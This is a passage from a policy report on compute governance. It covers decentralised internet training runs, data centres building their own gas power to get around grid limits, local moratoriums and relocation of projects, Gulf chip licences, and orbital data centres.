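Consilience did no better than guessing on this test, though it did better on others. Covenant-72B was a large advance. At least 70 contributors took part, with up to 20 groups at a time, and each group had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The groups trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary connections, which kept their chips busy about 94 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1 had kept its chips busy 82 per cent of the time, with a model a seventh of the size. Because anyone could join, Covenant AI's software rejected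 bad work by testing whether each contributor's update improved the model. It paid contributors through a blockchain.

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 on knowledge tests but did worse on some tests of common sense. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, notes in *ImportAI 449* that Llama 2 dates from 2023. Even if methods improved only threefold a year, an efficient developer in early 2026 could have matched Llama 2 with about a fifteenth of its compute, but Covenant AI used more than half as much as Llama 2. Lidin and colleagues attribute the remaining differences in scores mainly to data and training recipes, not to the network. INTELLECT-1 supports this view because, by Epoch AI's measure, it performed about as well as a small Alibaba model trained in the usual way with similar compute at around the same time. Weaker recipes probably hurt small companies' models more than training over the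 internet does.

All these runs are small by frontier standards. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so frontier runs are now roughly a hundred times larger than the biggest internet run. In December 2025, Epoch estimated a thousandfold gap, but its comparison used xAI's Grok 4, whose training was unusually large.

Covenant-72B's published batch sizes and timings imply that the run took about 80 days and averaged 7 × 10^16 FLOP a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than forty years. Epoch's figure for the network's effective speed is more than ten times higher, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, probably because it reflects the chips' peak speed rather than the work they did. On average, about 17 groups contributed to each update. If each group was the minimum size, together they had the equivalent of about 340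 H100s.

A later run tried to include people who own only ordinary graphics cards. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that 330 contributors trained over 40 days. The system divides the model among the participants, so none of them needs a machine that can hold it all or has the complete weights. The model's training error stayed close to that of a comparison run on a single cluster, but the network did only about as much work as 20 H100s would have done in a data centre.

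When someone claims to have trained a much larger model over the internet, it matters how long the training lasted. The company 0G promotes a method it used on a model with 107 billion weights. That run lasted 4,000 steps on a small dataset with a simulated connection, and 0G calls it a proof of concept.

Post-training is easier to spread than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, many machines can attempt tasks separately, send back their finished attempts, and occasionally collect an updated model, since they can work with a version that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines this way to post-train a model with 32 billion weights. The machines making attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, a smaller share of training will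 need a single large cluster.

### How large internet runs could become

Epoch AI found that compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen, because the networks would have to find enough chips.

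Two existing networks suggest how large a training network that pools many owners' computers might grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, was fast enough at its peak to complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about the size of GPT-4's. The Bitcoin network has drawn in about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a gigawatt data centre and a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A training network is less likely to reach Bitcoin's scale, because the owner of an H100 can already rent it out for about $2 an hour, and the network would have to match that price while getting less useful work from each chip.

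These runs matter most when a control aims to keep a fixed capability from small actors. If methods improve sixfold a year and volunteers can use them, a run the size of Covenant-72B's, done two years after that model came out, will match what took about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at its release. A regulator who looks only for large data centres would miss such a run. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, written for MIRI, Rahman (2026) warns that distributed training could let developers escape rules that assume large clusters, and recommends measures including chip tracking, whistleblowing, and cluster thresholds based on memory as well as compute.

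## Checking whether grid limits hold back data centres

Companies spread training over several sites mainly because no single site can get enough electricity. Nobody created that shortage to slow AI, and it most affects American companies, which can buy the best chips. The shortage is useful for judging restrictions because it shows how fast a rich developer can replace a scarce input when its government is mostly trying to help.

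### Why a connection takes years

A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. When a developer asks to connect one, grid planners model whether existing lines and power plants could serve it at the worst hour of the year, then list the upgrades needed, such as new transmission lines or larger transformers. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes the studies alone as a yearslong process. After the studies, a new high-voltage line often takes four to eight years to build in rich countries, and a large transformer can take two to four years to arrive.

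Developers also lengthen the queue by requesting power at several sites and building on only one. Planners have to study the duplicate requests too, and each request changes the study results for the others. An analyst at S&P Global said utilities' demand forecasts had risen by about 30 per cent a quarter since early 2024, a rate that would nearly triple them in a year.

Waits for a grid connection vary widely by region. Dominion Energy, the utility for Northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest new data centres there might wait up to seven years. In July 2026, one developer in West Texas expected a connection in 2028. Large customers in the most congested parts of the Netherlands face waits of up to ten years. Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin for several years. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections again, but only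 for data centres that provide generation or storage to match their demand.

According to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), the American grid has never connected more than about 10 gigawatts of new data centres in a year. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has the computing power of about 20 H100s and draws roughly 15 kilowatts, so the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship in 2026 need about 17 gigawatts, or 21 with cooling. BloombergNEF's chip-sales scenario puts 64 per cent of new AI capacity in the United States, which would need about 13 of those 21 gigawatts. Even at its record pace, the grid would fall about 3 gigawatts short, and data centres built for other purposes would widen the gap.

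### What developers build instead

On-site generation means power plants built at a data centre to serve it directly. The industry calls it "behind-the-meter" because the plant is on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Some sites draw on both the grid and their own plant, while others have no grid connection. Many developers plan to rely on their plant until the grid connection arrives, then keep it as backup.

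Nearly all of these plants burn natural gas. The main types, with sizes from Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, are these:

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas turbine | About 400 MW | Uses the least fuel when a steam turbine reuses its exhaust heat | Earliest delivery after 2030 |
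| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–115 MW | Changes output within 5 to 8 minutes | Burns more fuel; also scarce |
| Reciprocating engine, which works like a car's | 0.5–20 MW | Quick to make and install, from many suppliers | Less efficient, with more emissions and frequent servicing |
| Fuel cell | Small units in large banks | Makes power without a flame, so little smog-forming pollution | Nearly all orders go to one company, Bloom Energy |

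A power plant that isn't connected to the grid has to do some jobs that the grid normally does. During AI training, thousands of chips start and stop computing together, so their power demand rises and falls sharply. These swings wear out turbine shafts. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, demand swung by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and the company installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. Batteries also help keep turbines above about half their rated output, because many turbines pollute much more below that level.

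Batteries cannot easily replace the turbines fully. Circuit breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Turbines and engines supply five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells supply at most about twice theirs, which may not trip the breaker. A site that runs only on solar and batteries therefore needs extra equipment to stay safe. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, have run a 12-megawatt site in Nevada on solar and batteries since June 2025, with the grid as backup.

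### The spare capacity

The American grid is available about 99.93 per cent of the time, by Holbrook and colleagues' figures, so an average customer loses power for about six hours a year. A single generator is far less reliable, so a site without a grid needs spare machines. Suppose a site needs 1,000 megawatts, and each machine is out of service 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Matching the grid then takes this many machines:

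| Size of each machine | Needed to carry the load | Needed to match the grid | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 4 | 7 | 75% |
| 50 MW | 20 | 26 | 30% |
| 4 MW | 250 | About 277 | 11% |

Small engines waste more fuel, but a site that uses them needs less spare capacity because losing one removes little of its power. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each, which together supply over 2.1 gigawatts for 1.4 gigawatts of computers. Cooling uses some of the difference, and the rest is spare.

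But failures are not really independent. A pipeline fault would stop every engine at once, however many spares there were. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects without a grid connection plan for only 99 or 99.9 per cent availability.

### What it costs

A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. If on-site power costs $40 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the site pays about $350 million a year extra. The $40 is illustrative but reasonable. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant to power one gigawatt of computers costs about $5 billion. Paying that off over ten years at 10 per cent interest costs about $93 per megawatt-hour, and fuel brings the total above $120. Large grid customers often pay $60 to $90.

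The chips cost far more than the power. After cooling, a gigawatt can run about 55,000 B300 servers, which would cost $30 billion at the American price of $550,000 each. Spread over four years, that is $7.6 billion a year, so the more expensive power adds less than 5 per cent to that.

*Bypassing the Grid*, a report by Thomas for Cleanview, the market-research firm he founded, estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, twelve days of revenue would cover a year's extra power cost. Ten years of that extra cost would equal about four months of revenue, so building a power plant makes sense if it lets the data centre open much more than four months sooner. Costs other than power would lengthen the payback, but the wait for a grid connection usually takes years.

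Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a developer selling access to its models could earn much more, $100 billion a year from a gigawatt. That is closer to a ceiling than an average, since developers also need chips for research and training. On either figure, a government could not discourage on-site power by making it moderately more expensive. A tax that doubled the premium to $80 would take only about 6 per cent of Thomas's revenue estimate.

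### How much is actually running

Announcements have grown much faster than power plants. The table gives American figures in gigawatts.

| Count | Announced or planned | Under construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, February 2026 | 56 (46 projects) | – | – |
| Cleanview, June 2026 | About 90 (59 projects) | About 1 | About 2 |
| Global Energy Monitor, August 2026 | 189 | 16.9 | – |
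| Cleanview, October 2026 | More than 115 (over 100 plants) | 15.8 | 4.9 |

The February count is from Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, an earlier edition of Thomas's report. The October count is from Newsroom America. Martos (2026) published the August figures for Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks power plants. Her total is higher partly because it includes plants that mainly serve a data centre but are not on its side of the meter.

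The real increase in plants under construction was smaller than the fifteenfold rise in Cleanview's count over four months. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, says the count roughly quadrupled and running capacity nearly doubled. His October figures would then imply about 4 gigawatts under construction and 2.5 running in June, more than he reported at the time. Part of the apparent growth comes from better counting, because Cleanview rebuilt its tracker in between. Martos's figure, from a separate database, makes it very likely that around 16 gigawatts are now under construction.

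Most of the rest may never be built. Human Progress quotes Thomas as saying that about 30 per cent of proposed American gas plants have historically reached operation. S&P Global tracked 186 gigawatts of North American data centres planning on-site power, and expected 22 to 32 gigawatts of that capacity by 2030. More than half of the data-centre gas projects that Martos counted had not named a manufacturer for their turbines or engines. Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed no noticeable work for months, because the company had no tenant.

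The projects that do get built can move quickly. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, grid approval covered only 200 of the 300 megawatts that the first two buildings needed. According to Good (2026), Crusoe installed ten aircraft-derived turbines of 30 megawatts each, and the site opened in September 2025. Vantage Data Centers, facing a wait of many years in Virginia, trucked in eight turbines and began running on them the same month. Developers have kept buying generators, and *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 2026) reported another deal on 3 December.

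### xAI's turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, made on-site power famous. It opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024 on mobile gas turbines that it had installed within months, and later connected the site to the grid. By June 2026 it had 1,498 megawatts of turbines running for Colossus 1 and 2, about three-quarters of all the on-site capacity that Cleanview then counted.

The Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, but its power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines needed no air permit. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than twelve months. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines.

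The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act, which allows private groups to enforce it. It alleges that at least 27 turbines, with a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts, were installed without permits between August and December 2025. The Justice Department intervened for xAI in June, when the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). On 19 October the court refused to let the government end the case. The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government had the power to end it (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

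On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit, so the case continues. She ruled that the turbines do not qualify for the exemption for mobile sources, and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

The NAACP wants civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a violation, xAI could owe up to about $3.4 million a day. Thomas's revenue estimate implies that 495 megawatts of data centre capacity earn about $15 million a day, so even the largest plausible fine might not make the company regret starting early. An order to stop the turbines would matter much more, but they had already been running for most of a year by the time of the October ruling.

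### Cutting use at peak hours

Grids are built to meet demand in a few extreme hours, usually on hot afternoons or cold mornings, and have spare capacity for the rest of the year. A data centre that promises to cut its use in those hours therefore needs less new equipment. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the American grid could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up an average of 0.25 per cent of their yearly consumption. They did not model whether local lines could carry the power, so the real figure is probably lower.

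For a one-gigawatt site, the cost would be about $28 million a year (0.25 per cent of Thomas's revenue estimate), less than a tenth of the illustrative premium for on-site power. Training jobs can pause and resume. Services with waiting users are harder to interrupt, though a company could move some of the work to another site or switch to batteries.

Texas already has agreements of this kind. Its grid operator, ERCOT, reported that one between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data centre in Freestone County was approved in May 2026. When ERCOT orders it, the data centre must cut its power use or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

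Elsewhere, rules are still changing. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, found grid operators' rules for very large customers inadequate (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). In *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, predicted that customers ready to cut their use would get power sooner. But in October FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the operator serving Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, to cut off large customers that had not brought generation to match their demand. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

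PJM responded in November by proposing to study new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other operators focused on flexible demand and on customers who bring their own capacity. Faster studies would shorten the queue, but transmission lines would still take as long to build.

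### What holds up the workaround

Gas turbines are the obvious bottleneck. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, reported an 83-gigawatt backlog in its gas business in January, according to Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading*. Buyers now trade places in the queue. In the clearest public example that Holbrook and colleagues found, a delivery slot sold for 16 per cent above the turbine's fixed price, or 46 per cent with all costs included.

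Gas turbine manufacturers are expanding, and Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian company Ansaldo has come back to compete with them. Data-centre developers have also turned to engines, which utilities seldom want. Planned engine capacity for data centres more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 gigawatts. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders, up from 12 a year earlier. The engine maker INNIO expects to raise its output from 3.5 to about 10 gigawatts a year by 2030.

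More engines do not solve the other problems. Most of these have affected Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt plant in New Mexico for an Oracle data centre that OpenAI will use. Federal law requires a long review of any plant that could emit more than 250 tons of one pollutant a year. With good controls, a gas plant reaches that threshold at about 260 megawatts, so a gigawatt plant would emit almost four times that much. In November 2025 the developer applied for two turbine plants, each with emissions limits just below the threshold. State regulators doubted that they could enforce limits so close to it, and the public submitted about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit 92 per cent less nitrogen oxides.

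The fuel cells still need gas. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reported that New Mexico's top land official rejected the pipeline in July. In August the state's supreme court froze the new permit proceeding, and the contractual start date passed before the pipeline had an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 at best, and full power in mid-2028. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reported that Anthropic, which is moving towards building its own data centres, listed fuel prices and pipeline constraints among the risks in its October filing for a share sale.

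Reliability is another problem. Latitude Media reports that turbines have cracked at xAI's Memphis site and at small projects in Britain, and that some developers call large power companies for help because they have no maintenance staff. In July 2026 Vantage's turbines in Virginia failed for about 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel generators while residents complained of noise and burning lungs.

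Opposition to data centres is also growing. In July, New York halted construction of large data centres for up to a year, and lawmakers in 14 other states were considering bans or delays, according to S&P Global. November's ballot measures and elections added to the opposition. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, expects fewer on-site gas plants in some states as a result.

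### Whether the shortage has gone or moved

The resale price of turbine slots shows that the shortage has moved. Developers without a grid connection first competed for turbines, then for engines, and now compete for the transformers, switchgear, pipelines and electricians that every kind of plant needs. But each move has shortened the wait. An air permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states, and a pipeline around a year and a half, but a company can pursue both at once. For a rich developer in a state that welcomes gas plants, a reasonable estimate of the wait is one to three years, compared with up to seven for a grid connection in the worst places. A smaller company that cannot pay deposits on $5 billion of equipment gains much less.

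Power will probably keep limiting how much data-centre capacity companies can build. BloombergNEF expects American companies to build 63 gigawatts less capacity by 2033 than chip sales imply, because of energy constraints. It calculates that meeting its lower forecast would require 48 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2035 if the grid connects no more than 10 gigawatts a year. S&P Global's expectation of 22 to 32 gigawatts by 2030 is consistent with that. On-site plants have reduced the power shortage, but companies are still ordering chips faster than they can find electricity to run them.

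### Power as a deliberate control

Chinese developers have ample electricity but too few chips. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind. Huawei's chips do only about three-fifths as much computing as Nvidia's H100s with the same electricity, but all the AI chips that Huawei will make in 2026 need less than 2 gigawatts. No plausible limit on electricity would slow Chinese developers, so limiting power would not help American companies keep their lead. A limit that applied only to American companies would shrink that lead.

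A grid limit would also do little to stop small actors from reaching a given level of capability. The 37,000 H100s that can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months draw about 46 megawatts, or 55 with cooling. Thirteen engines like those in Shackelford County could supply that. The power needed to reach the same capability also falls every year as methods and chips improve. A B300 does about 1.7 times as much computing per kilowatt as an H100.

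Limiting electricity has some promise for the remaining aim, which is to slow every developer in a country at once. The leading companies now need gigawatts for experiments and for serving users, so a ceiling on power would limit the growth of their total compute even if it never stopped a training run. Governments already decide who may connect to the grid and who gets an air permit.

Governments would find it hard to hold back data centres by limiting their power supply. Hospitals and factories also need turbines, so a government would have to restrict sales to data centres rather than turbine sales in general. If it limited only grid connections, companies would switch to on-site gas, and if it limited gas, some would switch to fuel cells or solar panels. In the United States, the authority to refuse projects is also split among many separate bodies. Texas authorised a proposed 560-megawatt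 fuel-cell plant in under a month for a $900 fee, while New Mexico has held up Project Jupiter for more than a year. The federal government currently opposes such limits, as the Justice Department's support for xAI's turbines shows.

Electricity may be more useful for finding data centres, as Sastry and colleagues suggested, than for limiting them. On-site power plants leave further records, such as air permits and gas contracts, and Thomas built much of his list from records like these. A regulator could do the same, or require developers to report their computing capacity when they apply for power.

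## Following data centres that move

A company that cannot get a data centre approved in one place can apply in another. If it succeeds, the refusal has delayed it and cost it some money, but it ends up with the same compute. Any control that works through land, permits or electricity has this weakness, because the government that imposes it has power only over its own territory.

### Refusals in the United States

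On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 measures that passed and 13 pro-industry measures that failed. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review of large developments. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the votes in Ohio and seven in Illinois.

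Twenty of the measures impose full bans, partial bans or six-month moratoriums, and nine were advisory votes with no legal force. Four of the Ohio bans apply only above 25 megawatts, about what 20,000 H100s draw, not counting cooling.

Counties and states have gone further than most towns. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Montgomery County in Maryland imposed an 18-month pause on permits for sites of 25 megawatts or more. New York's governor halted projects above 50 megawatts on 14 July, the first statewide pause. More than 12 gigawatts of large projects were seeking grid connections in the state at the time, according to Data Center Watch (2026) in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*.

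Texas had far more at stake when Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the state grid on 3 August, pending an audit. BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts, as Patel (2026) reports in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. But state environmental regulators were reviewing data-centre permits again by 18 November, according to Rains (2026) in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. That part of the pause lasted about three and a half months, much less than the years a grid connection can take anyway.

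A national moratorium is still a proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would stop data centre construction until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The bill's purpose is to control AI, whereas most local measures address water, noise and electricity bills. In July it had few supporters in Congress. On 17 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, a group of current and incoming House members called for Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). President Trump wants more data centres and could veto the bill, so it is unlikely to become law before 2029.

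### What happens to a refused project

Several trackers count the projects that local opposition stops, but their totals are hard to compare because they count different things. Data Center Watch, run by the risk-analysis firm 10a Labs, combines blocked and delayed projects. Relae, whose figures McLaren (2026) gives in *Data center cancellations double*, counts only projects that ended, as does Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), which is based on public records and local media. The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

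| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July–September | Cancelled | – | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap News | January–September | Cancelled | – | At least $260 billion |

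For the same three months, Heatmap's total is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks its own figure is still too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose a value. It also finds that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled. Local governments formally denied seven of Relae's 16 projects, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

Dollars are a poor guide to lost computing capacity. A gigawatt costs about $44 billion including the chips, the buildings and a power plant, but about $9 billion for the buildings alone. Heatmap's $260 billion could represent 6 gigawatts or nearly 30, depending on what each developer included in its announcement. Six gigawatts is more than half of what the American grid has connected in its best year, and 30 would take almost three years at that rate.

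Many of the cancelled projects would never have opened. In August the Texas grid operator had more than 1,800 projects totalling 474 gigawatts in its queue, over five times the state's record demand, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Many of these requests are duplicates, and refusing a developer one of its spare sites does it little harm.

The trackers follow sites, not companies, so their totals do not measure how much capacity developers rebuilt elsewhere. Spending is indirect evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, with more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. In May, Moody's nevertheless raised its forecast of capital spending by six large American data-centre companies to $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027. The companies might have spent even more without the refusals. But a shortage of sites was clearly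 not holding back their budgets, and most of them were probably still limited mainly by electricity or equipment.

### Two refused projects

The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, was one of the largest data-centre developments ever proposed, with about 22 million square feet of buildings and 14 electrical substations. County supervisors approved it by four votes to three in December 2023, although their planning staff had recommended refusal. Homeowners and a battlefield preservation group sued, arguing that the county had not advertised its hearings properly. A judge voided the approvals in August 2025, an appeals court agreed on 31 March 2026, and the county then gave up, as Tom's Hardware reports. Compass, one of the two developers, abandoned its campus of more than 800 acres. The other, QTS, was still fighting in court in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Giant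 Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026).

The opponents won because of a procedural mistake, but the effect on the developers was the same as a refusal. The developers lost more than two years after the vote and whatever they had spent on the site. Compass can build in another county with the same money, but it has to start again on land, zoning and power.

Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona, changed its design instead of moving. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which would have given it city water. In response, the developer, Beale Infrastructure, switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. It kept the site outside the city limits and arranged to buy power from the local utility, under a contract that state regulators approved that December.

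The two cases differ in who held the permission that the project could not do without. Prince William controlled the zoning, while Tucson controlled only one way of getting water. Where a county controls the zoning, even large concessions may not win approval. Pinal County, also in Arizona, rejected the La Osa project by four votes to one in August 2026 after its developer had offered to cut it by 80 per cent, according to the law firm Holland & Hart.

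### Whether the neighbours join in

When developers are refused, they look for places that are more willing to host them. CoStar, a property news and data company, quotes the view that new local rules are "directing growth, not preventing it", and names Vernon, an industrial city near Los Angeles, as one alternative. Texas attracted many projects because it was more willing. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that when Hill County, south of Dallas, paused construction in May, a commissioner complained that developers had found "a sweet spot" in a state with few regulations. Three months later, the state paused data centre construction too.

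Refusals spread partly because developers take their projects to new places. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month one when developers approached nearby towns, although none had applied there. Independence County, Arkansas, has banned data centres until 2031 without receiving a specific proposal. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) collects these cases, which suggest that relocation gets harder with time, since communities hear about projects elsewhere before developers reach them. But the United States has about 3,000 counties, and a company needs only a few willing ones with good power lines.

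Singapore is the clearest case of a local limit pushing data centres across a border. The government stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022 because they were using so much of the island's electricity. Developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021, and by 2024 it had more than 1.3 gigawatts running, under construction or planned. Cheap land and power would have drawn some of that capacity anyway, but Singapore's pause reduced its own electricity demand far more than the region's.

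### The Gulf

Refusals have played a smaller part in moves between continents. In May 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and others announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The same month, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, an AI company that aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Elon Musk's xAI later agreed to use a 500-megawatt site that Humain would develop.

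The Gulf offered cheap energy, state investors with hundreds of billions of dollars, and governments that can approve land and power without a county vote. The Gulf sites mostly add to the American ones, since OpenAI was planning several times as much capacity in the United States. But they show where projects could go if American sites became much harder to get.

Since October 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the US and the UAE had a preliminary agreement to allow up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips into the UAE each year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

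The 35,000 chips were about a third of G42's share for one year under the reported agreement. With cooling, they need about 80 megawatts, so they would use only two-fifths of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase. The licences, more than land or electricity, determined how quickly a Gulf company could fill its data centres with chips.

The United States has the most bargaining power before the chips ship. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the United States can refuse to send more, but it cannot take back the ones already there if the host government changes its policy or takes over the site. The first G42 licence covers the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s, equal to 5 per cent of the compute in China at the end of 2025. Losing control of that many would matter, though less than the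 smuggling already has. Losing control of chips would matter far more at the scale of the 2025 agreement, which is more than a million H100-equivalents a year.

Moving data centres abroad can also expose them to war. On 1 March 2026, during the US and Israeli conflict with Iran, drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged one of its sites in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Customers who have prepared can copy data and models abroad in hours or days, but nobody can evacuate tens of thousands of chips with their cooling and power equipment. A company that trains in the Gulf therefore needs spare capacity elsewhere, or one attack could stop its work for months.

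### Data centres in orbit

Some companies propose to avoid land, neighbours and the grid by putting data centres in orbit. A satellite in the right orbit has sunlight almost all the time. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025 and used it to run and train small models. Google plans to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission in January 2026 for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. China had launched 12 computing satellites by May 2025, the start of a planned network of 2,800. The capacity proposed in filings is enormous, but Starcloud's satellite has only about as much as one chip on the ground.

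Heat is the best-known difficulty. On Earth, air or water carries it away from the chips. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and a panel at 60°C radiates about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre, counting both faces. A gigawatt of computers would need at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, plus nearly three square kilometres of solar panels. This is physically possible if the area is divided among thousands of satellites, but the radiators and solar panels add to the weight that must be launched.

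For now, data centres in orbit are too heavy to launch at a reasonable cost. One of SpaceX's recent Starlink satellites weighs about 575 kilograms and has panels for about 28 kilowatts, or roughly 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At that ratio, a gigawatt would weigh about 20,000 tonnes. Launching it at $3,000 a kilogram would cost around $60 billion, compared with about $5 billion for a gas plant on the ground. It would also take more than a thousand Falcon 9 flights, and SpaceX flew about 165 in 2025. Google's researchers estimate that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram for the idea to start to make sense, and they think this is possible by the mid-2030s. Launching a gigawatt would then cost about $4 billion.

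Cheaper rockets would help less with repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days, a rate of 9 per cent of the chips a year. If every such fault were permanent and no chip could be replaced, a satellite would have about 62 per cent of its chips working after five years. The true loss would be smaller, because a restart clears some faults. Radiation looks less serious than one might expect. Google exposed its own AI chips to a proton beam, and the memory, the most sensitive part, began to behave irregularly only at nearly three times the dose it would receive in five years in orbit.

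Training a large model would also require satellites to fly only a few hundred metres apart to exchange data quickly enough. Inference doesn't require this, so orbital computing will probably begin with inference. Until launch prices fall more than tenfold, a developer who cannot get a permit in Virginia will do much better building in Texas or Abu Dhabi than in orbit.

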